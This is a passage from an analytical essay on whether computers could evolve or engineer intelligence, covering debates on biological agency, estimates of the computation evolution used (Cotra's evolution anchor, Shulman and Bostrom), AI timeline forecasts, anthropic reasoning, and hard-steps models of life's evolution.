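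Research on affordances has moved in this direction. In earlier experiments, which used toy settings, people programmed by hand what counted as completing an action. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) instead has a language model predict the results of actions on objects on a table. In its example, a robot can pick up a block if its hand is beside the block, but not from across the room. The model can predict this because it was trained on human text. This is progress on the problem of having to write everything down, but the example doesn't involve a new use for the block.

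A language model's suggestion to crack the coconut on the engine block would also prove little, because the example has been in print since 2022 and people have written a lot about improvised tools. A better test would give a robot unfamiliar objects and a task that requires using them in ways its training data doesn't describe. Roli and colleagues think only blind luck could get a robot through several such steps. If robots regularly did much better than chance, the engine-block argument would be wrong about them.

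### Whether the simulation would be too large

The claim that no feasible simulation could capture enough of evolution is more modest and more plausible. It is compatible with everything known about physics. If true, it would rule out rerunning evolution in detail, but an engineer might still produce intelligence without most of that detail.

The literature on organisms and algorithms contains little about whether a simulation of evolution would have to reproduce its physical details. The practical obstacles that Jaeger lists concern machines that build their own hardware, and he doesn't estimate how much computation it would take to simulate a cell or a population. Anyone defending the claim that physical details are necessary would have to show which ones evolution needed. Experiments in which selection exploited unplanned properties of real hardware are more relevant to that question than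 this literature is.

### Behaviour without an agent

Jaeger sometimes claims instead that a simulation might do what organisms do without being an agent. He says programmers can definitely emulate self-production at some level. The mathematician John von Neumann designed patterns in a grid of cells that built copies of themselves, and later researchers wrote programs whose operations change their own rules. Jaeger doubts that even a full simulation of this kind would be alive, and thinks it would also miss some of an organism's behaviour.

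An engineer who cares about behaviour would lose nothing if the simulation lacked only agency. Roli and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation by observation, which would leave their argument without practical importance. People are easy to fool. At the Exploratorium in San Francisco, a dot of red light moves away whenever a visitor tries to touch it. It seems to be escaping on purpose, but it works by simple feedback.

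They answer that organisms also maintain and repair themselves, which laboratories should eventually be able to test, and that their account of agency explains more than an account based on inputs and outputs. Such tests might well distinguish a bacterium from a laptop, but it isn't obvious why something has to repair itself to solve problems. Their best answer is that only a system with needs will keep finding new problems for itself, as people do and a program playing Go does not. This is again a claim about behaviour, and it would be false if a program without a metabolism also kept finding new problems for itself.

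Other biologists accept that organisms are agents without concluding that computers can't be. In *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, a reply to critics of biological agency, Philip Ball compares agency to the freezing of water, which is real even though it comes from the interactions of molecules. He doesn't consider agency an alternative to explanations by mechanism or natural selection. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* argues that whether to describe an organism as a machine depends on the task. An orthopaedic surgeon should see your body as a machine, but a psychotherapist should not. This approach is sensible for surgeons, but it doesn't settle whether a simulated organism would be intelligent.

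The most useful recent proposal comes from within the same tradition. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, start from a model of the self-making cell that Jaeger also uses, and they agree that manipulating symbols is not enough for agency. But they object to accounts that treat agency as a basic gift of life and never say what evidence would count against it. They replace the single line between organisms and machines with four conditions:

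- Autonomy: the system regenerates the parts that keep it going.
- Goal-directedness: it tends to maintain or restore the conditions it needs to survive.
- Agency: it changes how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness: it can remake the very terms on which its future survival depends, including its senses and its means of acting.

A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all, and López-Díaz and Gershenson propose provisional tests for each, in artificial systems as well as living ones. They still regard an organism's purposes as its own, unlike those of a hammer. But they say this difference alone can't separate every organism from every possible machine.

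A similar dispute exists about consciousness, which may depend on being alive according to the neuroscientist Anil Seth's biological naturalism. The question about intelligence is narrower, since even Roli and colleagues limit their conclusion to current kinds of computers. They suggest that robots made from living cells might escape the limits they describe, but this makes them uneasy because a machine that really chose its own goals might choose different ones from ours.

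## How much computation evolution used

Jaeger and his colleagues never estimated how large a simulation of evolution would have to be. Several AI forecasters have tried, and their estimates range from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ operations. The estimates differ so much that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

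### Counting neurons

In an evolutionary algorithm, testing the candidates usually takes the most computation. Shulman and Bostrom reason that to test a creature for intelligence, a program would probably have to simulate its brain as it developed, learned and thought. They therefore count neurons rather than organisms.

One estimate of the number of neurons in all animals starts with insects, of which there are about 10¹⁹. It assumes each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, which is generous because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, mammals and everything else gives 10²⁵. People hardly affect this total. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or less than 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

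How much computation one neuron needs depends on how closely the program imitates it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, so the program has to run a billion times faster than evolution did. Multiplying the computation required per second by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives the total.

| How the program models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
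|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons lumped together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neurons (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one should be about 10³⁴. The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of steady progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds almost 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring the fastest supercomputer to nearly 10³¹ FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the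 corrected lower figure.

### Counting worms

The best-known estimate is 10⁴¹ FLOP, from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train TAI with 2020 methods. Nobody could measure this, so she compared it with six biological quantities, which she called anchors. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans.

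She multiplied three numbers:

- Time: the ancestors of animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which is 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds. She rounded this to 10¹⁶.
- Population: there are between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, alive today. She assumed that a typical ancestral population was about as large, at 10²¹.
- Computation per animal: the nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she allowed 10⁴ FLOP/s for the whole worm, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.

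The worms therefore perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, perform nearly as much, 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, but the human population has been in the billions only very recently.

With their lowest figure for computation per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom also get 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the animals in the world, so their total differs from Cotra's only because she used a shorter time. The agreement in FLOP/s is partly a coincidence, because Cotra assumes about 3 × 10²³ worm neurons at some 30 FLOP/s each, while Shulman and Bostrom assume 30 times as many neurons at one FLOP/s each. If both estimates had used the very simple model of a single neuron, at 1,000 FLOP/s, Cotra's total would have been about 3 × 10⁴² FLOP and Shulman and Bostrom's about 3 × 10⁴⁴.

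Cotra said she had not investigated these inputs thoroughly. She also suspected her total might be too low, because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons. For an animal with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might even take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She did not correct for this. She also made no deduction for the ways engineers could improve on natural selection, and hoped the two omissions would roughly cancel, which she called "an easy fudge".

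### The cost of a world

Both counts cover only brains. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, but a program has to calculate whatever its creatures see, eat and run away from. Nuño Sempere made this criticism of Cotra's figure, and Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* puts his estimate of the extra computation at between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Adding this to 10⁴¹ FLOP barely changes the total. But 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP spread over 10¹⁶ seconds is less than one operation every ten seconds for each square metre of the Earth's surface. That is too little to simulate much of a world, so the total is better treated as a minimum.

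If the program used as much computation on the environment as on the brains, another 10²⁵ FLOP/s, each ten-by-ten-metre plot of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly what a games console of the 2010s could do. That might be enough to simulate the surroundings of an animal the size of a dog. Divided among 10²¹ worms, though, the same computation leaves only 10⁴ FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings, and a worm pushing through wet soil touches a great many grains. The environment would therefore add relatively little computation if only the larger animals need a detailed one, but it could take up most of the total if the worms do too.

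Jennifer Lin added in a review that the creatures need bodies, with senses and some means of acting, and that the simulation has to allow as wide a range of brain designs as evolution explored. She thought this could take a significant share of the total but did not say how much. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which selection could still produce intelligence, and gave up. They had also noticed that estimating the minimum engineers would need is different from measuring what evolution did, which was the reason for using evolution as an anchor.

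Engineers could avoid simulating a world by giving the creatures robot bodies and releasing them into the real world. Shulman and Bostrom point out that those robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild, so evolution would run no faster than it does in nature. Important steps might take millions of years.

If the physical details matter, as some people who think intelligence depends on living material would say, the computation required is far greater. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* counts atoms instead of neurons. It multiplies 10²⁸ atoms per person by 10¹⁰ people, then by 10⁶ to include other life and its surroundings, and assumes one calculation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. The post gives the result as 10⁷⁰, but these factors multiply to 10⁶⁰. One calculation per second is also far too few, as the post acknowledges. Molecular simulations usually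 advance in steps of one or two femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds each), so one on this scale would need roughly 10⁷⁵ FLOP.

Ege Erdil used physics to estimate an upper bound. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he divided the energy that the Earth received from the Sun by the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that no animal comes close to that limit, so they substituted the efficiency of a human brain and of a human body. This gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly less than Cotra's total.

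These figures are much too low for the method described. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 1.7 × 10³³ joules in 10¹⁶ seconds. At the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, this is enough to erase 6 × 10⁵³ bits. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts could do nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP with the same energy. The published totals make sense only if they count a tiny fraction of the sunlight, perhaps the part that ends up as food for animals. If they count all of it, the result is a loose upper limit about a million times higher than Cotra's figure, which doesn't confirm that figure.

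### Fifty seconds of evolution

AI developers have used far less computation than these totals. As of July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI systems, estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies seldom publish such numbers, so the estimates can be rough and there may have been larger runs. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative.

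Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the computation used to train Grok 4. By her count, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that a data center Microsoft is building in Wisconsin should be able to train more than 225 models the size of GPT-4 every month by the end of 2027. Each of those models would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the data center would need nearly two trillion years to reach 10⁴¹.

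The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach 10⁴¹ in some 20 years. But much of the growth has come from spending more money, and nobody can keep multiplying a budget for that long. If developers relied only on cheaper computing, with the price halving every 2.5 years as Cotra assumed, they would need about 120 years. She expected the price to stop falling long before then, after a millionfold drop.

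So no computer now in prospect will rerun evolution neuron by neuron. That doesn't mean today's systems are 14 orders of magnitude short of human intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, as much as evolution used in a hundredth of a second. Cotra remarks that if the same amount of computation always produced the same ability, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, probably tiny creatures like jellyfish. But it beat nearly all human players. FLOP are not even a reliable guide to which of two language models is better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

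### Where fourteen orders of magnitude could come from

Evolving intelligence on a computer would require reducing the computation by a factor of about 10¹⁴, or more if the environment is hard to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all anyone knows, engineers could reduce it by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's total down to 20,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4, and a reduction of 25 would bring it down to what the K computer could do in one second. This range includes both impossible and trivial amounts of computation, so it gives very little support to the argument that computers will soon be able to repeat evolution.

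Shorter tests could save about five orders of magnitude of computation, because simulating a creature's brain for a 30-year life uses about 260,000 times as much as simulating it for an hour. Hour-long tests work only for abilities that show up within the hour. Cotra thinks that some of the important ones may not, because evolution may have selected people for learning complicated skills over months or years, and a test of that has to last about as long. Shorter tests would also save much less on worms, which live for only a few weeks.

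Cotra also thinks that natural populations were far too large for efficient computing, since their size depended on how many animals the environment could support. Smaller populations would reduce the computation needed to spread a useful mutation, but not the computation needed to find one. If a useful mutation occurs once in a million births, a program has to simulate about a million lives to find it, whether in one large generation or many small ones. Once found, the mutation takes the same number of generations to go from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent however large the population is, and each generation takes less computation to simulate if it contains fewer animals. How much an engineer would gain from smaller populations therefore depends on how much of evolution's time was spent waiting for useful mutations and how much was spent spreading them.

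She also suggests using a measure of success that depends less on luck. In nature, a flood may kill a cleverer animal and spare a duller one. An artificial test can exclude such accidents, so fewer trials are needed to tell which animal is cleverer.

### Whether neurons are the right thing to count

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* raises a more basic objection to Cotra's total. As a child learns, activity in her brain changes the brain, usually for the better, so it makes sense to add that activity up. Evolution improves the genome instead, and activity in a worm's nervous system, like activity in its gut, affects the genome only through the number of offspring the worm leaves. The post concludes that neurons have no "privileged position" in evolution, and that a fair count would include everything else in the organism and its surroundings.

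This is right about what evolution did, but Shulman and Bostrom still have a good reason to count neurons: an engineer who only wants intelligence can leave out the gut but must run the brain to find out how well it works. Their estimate and Cotra's are best understood as the computation needed to test brains at the rate evolution tested them, not as a measure of how much information evolution gained from the tests.

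Counting lives gives a better idea of the size of evolution's search. If a worm lives for about 2 × 10⁶ seconds and its nervous system runs at 10⁴ FLOP/s, it performs 2 × 10¹⁰ operations in its life, so 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough for 5 × 10³⁰ lives. This is near the low end of the estimate in Baum's *What is Thought?*, which very roughly puts the number of creatures that have ever lived between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰. Selection got very little information from each life, so a search that learned more from each trial could succeed with far fewer trials.

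Almost all of the total also comes from animals that never came near human intelligence. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, or 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds. Even with 10⁷ individuals alive at any time, each with a modern human brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the computation over that period comes to 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, 50,000 times less than the evolution anchor. An engineer who could start with something like an ape might therefore need far less computation, although still about four billion times as much as Grok 4's training used.

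Cotra's genome anchor starts from the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than finished brains. She supposed that engineers might build a network that had as many parameters as a human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, and took as much computation to run as a brain. If the network needed data in the same proportion to its parameters as ordinary networks do, and each example lasted from one to 32 years, training it would take about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, some 30 million times less than the evolution anchor.

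She doubted that anyone could design such a network soon, and she checked this against a smaller case. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. She calculated that, by the same reasoning, a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain should have been able to learn to pick up new video games as well as people do, using about $2.25 million of computation. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn new skills this quickly, but none had succeeded by 2020.

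### An estimate or a ceiling

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent, which was her probability that the requirement is roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. But she thought there was about a 90 percent chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. Her argument for this upper bound doesn't depend on worms. In 2020, 10⁴¹ FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford. It would be enough to train a network a hundred million times as large as the largest of the day, with far more data than such a network would normally need. She doubted that any expert could be confident that training on this scale would fail, since hardly any had considered it. She could understand someone who put the chance of success at 75 percent, but not someone who put it at 50 percent or less.

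Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could in 1920, and nobody could have predicted that change from trends in the efficiency of existing machines.

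This is a serious objection to using 10⁴¹ as a prediction. It matters much less if 10⁴¹ is a ceiling, because a better approach can only reduce the computation needed. The ceiling could be too low if Cotra left something out, such as an environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate or a large allowance for luck. Treating evolution as a ceiling also assumes that engineers' methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. That seems safe for recognizing objects and controlling movement, where trained networks have made a lot of progress with far less computation than evolution used, but nobody has yet shown it for general intelligence. Even the post that raised the ceiling to 10⁶⁰ says there is little reason to expect that engineers will need that much computation, since they can study brains that already work.

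Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, complained that Cotra's forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. If it gets cheap enough, even an absurd project like simulating 500 million years of animal life becomes affordable. This criticism applies more to the evolution anchor than to the others. Cotra's model gives the anchor an even chance of becoming affordable only around 2090, and that date depends on allowing algorithms to become as much as 100,000 times more efficient than those of 2020.

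Cotra's overall forecast gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2052. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander thinks the original was about twenty years too late. He attributes the error mainly to her estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. She had relied largely on one study of image recognition and expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200 percent. Together, better algorithms and more computing power multiplied developers' effective resources by 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

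Alexander argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor based on a network the size of a human brain that learns tasks lasting hours or days. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10⁴¹.) Her forecast was wrong, but if he is right, its accuracy can't be used to judge her estimate of evolution's computation.

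Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and his prediction has been more accurate so far. He had reasoned that either the existing methods would work quickly or people would find new ones. Alexander thinks the existing methods worked, and that the most important change since, the arrival in 2024 of models that use more computation while they answer, was too small to count as the new approach Yudkowsky had in mind. If developers do reach human-level intelligence with, say, 10³⁰ FLOP, that will be eleven orders of magnitude below Cotra's ceiling. We would not know from that alone how much of the difference came from searching better than evolution did and how much from training on text by people whom evolution had already made intelligent.

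## Whether the evolution of intelligence was likely or lucky

Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is an estimate for one run of evolution on one planet, so it is an upper bound only if one run is usually enough. One run was enough on Earth. But if evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, as in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, the few civilizations that arose would still find that one run had been enough on their planet, just as they would if evolution succeeded on most planets. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because we can only observe evolution from a planet where observers evolved.

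We therefore can't determine from our existence alone whether intelligence evolves easily. Some philosophers think our existence is still some evidence, and an example unrelated to evolution shows the disagreement most clearly.

### Ten people or a thousand

God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows these rules. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

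According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your reference class, which is the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000. The probability of heads is therefore

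(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99 percent.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favor hypotheses with more observers. Tails would create a hundred times as many people, so before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number then favors heads by the same factor, so heads and tails each end up with a probability of 50 percent.

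The same reasoning applies to intelligence, with hard intelligence in place of heads and easy intelligence in place of tails. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members live where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true, so finding that it evolved here favors neither. SIA strongly favors easy intelligence because it would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the biological evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard intelligence is false.

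They add that if intelligence arose very quickly and reliably, few civilizations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, so SIA favors moderate difficulty over extreme ease. But it still makes Hard Intelligence very unlikely.

That is a very strong conclusion to draw from one's own existence, and SIA leads to stranger ones. Anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. SSA's weakness is that its answer depends on the reference class. If you count only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, learning your room number leaves the probability of heads at 50 percent. Philosophers have not settled the matter. I would not rely on SIA to argue that intelligence evolves easily, so I mostly assume SSA below and look for evidence that the selection effect can't distort.

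### What evolved more than once

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), whatever our existence required will appear in our past, however improbable it was. Traits that our existence didn't require are better evidence of how readily evolution produces them. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, you start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent of planets like ours or on all of them. Learning that bats echolocate should then make you favor the second view by 100 to 1.

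Clever animals outside our line of descent are evidence of the same kind. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

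Convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits, makes it much less plausible that complex learning or tool use in these animals took extraordinary luck. But it can't reveal luck that all these animals share. Shulman and Bostrom point out that their wormlike common ancestor already had neurons, which they say evolved only once. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some similarly obscure inheritance may have made large brains possible.

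In birds, mammals and reptiles, information from the senses passes through three kinds of neuron in the outer part of the brain. One receives the input, another combines it with other signals, and a third sends the result elsewhere. Biologists have long argued about whether the three groups inherited this circuit from their common ancestor, some 320 million years ago, or evolved it separately. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, published in *Science* in February 2025 by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, addressed this question by comparing how the circuit develops in chicks, geckos and mice.

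Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) describes a study of when each kind of neuron appears in chick embryos. Researchers injected the embryos at three stages with a marker that labels newly formed cells. In one major chick circuit, the neurons that receive input form first, whereas in the mouse cortex other neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic brain, and their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, mature into different types. The researchers concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar function. Co-author Marco Grillo compares them to the wings of birds and bats.

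This is good evidence that evolution can reach useful brain wiring by more than one route, but weaker evidence about how much the ancestor contributed. The inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, are very similar in chicks and mice. Geckos build one circuit in the same order as mammals and another in the same order as birds, so part of the developmental programme may be older than the split between the two lineages. The argument also assumes that circuits with a common origin keep developing in the same way, and a circuit for processing sights and sounds is far from general intelligence.

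As Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that human-level intelligence was unlikely to evolve because only one of some 50 billion species had achieved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that an outcome can be likely if many paths lead to it, even if each path is unlikely. Mayr's count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. People have already driven many species to extinction, and they now occupy the niche that a second such species would need.

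Shulman lists three ways to read the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. The move from a chimpanzee's or crow's intelligence to ours may have been extremely lucky. Or, by luck, the common ancestor may have had a type of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Convergence alone doesn't show which of these is right, but the dates of the major steps provide some evidence.

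### Locks, planets and hard steps

Intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out this coincidence in 1983. Evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar amounts of time.

Carter compared how long intelligence usually takes to evolve with how long a planet stays habitable. If intelligence usually evolves much faster, we should probably have appeared much earlier. If the two times are usually about equal, that is an unexplained coincidence. If intelligence usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it before they become uninhabitable, so their inhabitants will find, as we do, that it took much of the habitable period. Carter preferred the third explanation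 and proposed that our evolution included one or more hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than the time available.

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, explains the consequences with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about people who succeed. With no time limit, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In his example of a success, they take about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. You can recognize the two easy locks from these times, but the times for the three hard ones are too similar to tell them apart. Even a lock that took a million years on average would typically take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful run.

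The same thing happens on planets. Suppose a planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years and a necessary step takes 55 billion years on average. The chance that it happens in time is about one in ten. Because the chance in any given year hardly changes, a success is about equally likely to come early, in the middle or late. If a second necessary step takes 5,500 billion years on average, its chance of happening in time is about one in a thousand, and the chance that both happen in the right order is about one in 20,000. On the planets that succeed, the two steps divide the habitable period into three parts that average about 1.8 billion years each, so you couldn't tell from the dates that one step was a hundred times harder than the other.

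In general, *n* hard steps divide the period into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length, and the last part is the time left after observers appear. If 1.1 of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years remain, the simplest estimate is four hard steps. Carter originally proposed one or two because he thought Earth would stay habitable for about as long as the Sun burned steadily. He revised the estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

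The model also limits the number of hard steps. If *n* hard steps all happen within the 5.5 billion years, the probability that they are complete after 4.4 billion is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ, which is 21 percent for seven steps but about one in 70,000 for fifty. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck can't have helped our ancestors at hundreds of separate points, so ordinary selection must have been enough between a few hard steps.

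They also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, because two would rarely fall so close together. One remains possible, since observers may appear soon after the last hard step, and Carter suggested that a final breakthrough in the brain was such a step. The inference is weaker if disasters can undo earlier progress. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that such setbacks can make hard steps happen quickly or cluster together.

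### How rare the dates make us

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a calculation. They fixed the number of steps and used the dates to estimate how long each step takes on average. Their fullest version has four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They began with almost no opinion about the averages, spreading their belief evenly over orders of magnitude from the time a fast bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated on the dates and corrected for the fact that we could only have observed a success.

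| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in time | Belief before using the dates | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 percent | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than one in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than one in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

There are roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, so on these figures we are probably alone in it. The dates are strong evidence against fast steps, because several steps took hundreds of millions of years. But they can't distinguish a step that takes a hundred billion years on average from one that takes a billion times longer, for the same reason that the hard locks look alike. The probability we give the extreme cases therefore depends on our starting assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that in a version with three steps, capping the average time per step at 40 billion years would leave a 10 percent probability that the chance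 of intelligence is better than one in ten. They consider that cap unrealistically low, given how little anyone knows about these steps. Adopting SIA would reverse their result.

Even if our own history was improbable, other histories might lead to intelligence too. According to a letter in Inference, the reviewer Charles Lineweaver accepts the low odds for our history but doubts that we can infer anything about planets where the same transitions may never happen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if much easier routes existed, we should expect our own history to have followed one. This is reasonable for routes open to natural selection, but engineers may be able to use others.

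### Late because of oxygen

The calculation assumes that each step was equally likely to happen in any year after the previous one. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that conditions on Earth didn't allow most of these steps until late in its history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 percent of Earth's history so far. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but even they probably couldn't have evolved until about 2.2 billion years ago. On this view, humans evolved late because Earth became habitable for us late, and the steps themselves may have been likely.

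Mills and colleagues also have to explain why the candidate steps seem to have happened only once. Evidence of other occurrences may have disappeared. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of algae and plants captured a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into part of its own cell. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought the earlier capture was unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if such a small group had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have learned of it. The first success may also block later ones. For example, the first bacteria to produce oxygen could have outcompeted any rivals that were still evolving the ability.

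These explanations are plausible, and they mean we can't infer that a step was improbable just because it happened once. But they don't show that the steps were probable. A lack of oxygen could explain why human intelligence didn't evolve a billion years ago, even if it was still unlikely to evolve once there was enough oxygen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen. This made faster steps more likely, but they still found a more than 60 percent probability that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in 10¹². That figure depends on the same starting assumptions as before.

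Mills and colleagues say they haven't disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, since otherwise intelligence would still have depended on luck, only in geology rather than biology. Telescopes may eventually help test the models by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of older Earth-like planets. Many should have it if the steps are easy, but few would if a step on the way to oxygen is hard.

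### Luck that an engineer can ignore

Much of this luck, if it was luck, makes no difference to someone writing a program. A computer doesn't need a stable climate, a breathable atmosphere or a planet that asteroids seldom hit. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps as the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. An engineer can skip the first four unless they contributed something to how brains work. If intelligence is rare in the universe because complex cells are rare, an algorithm for it may still be easy to find.

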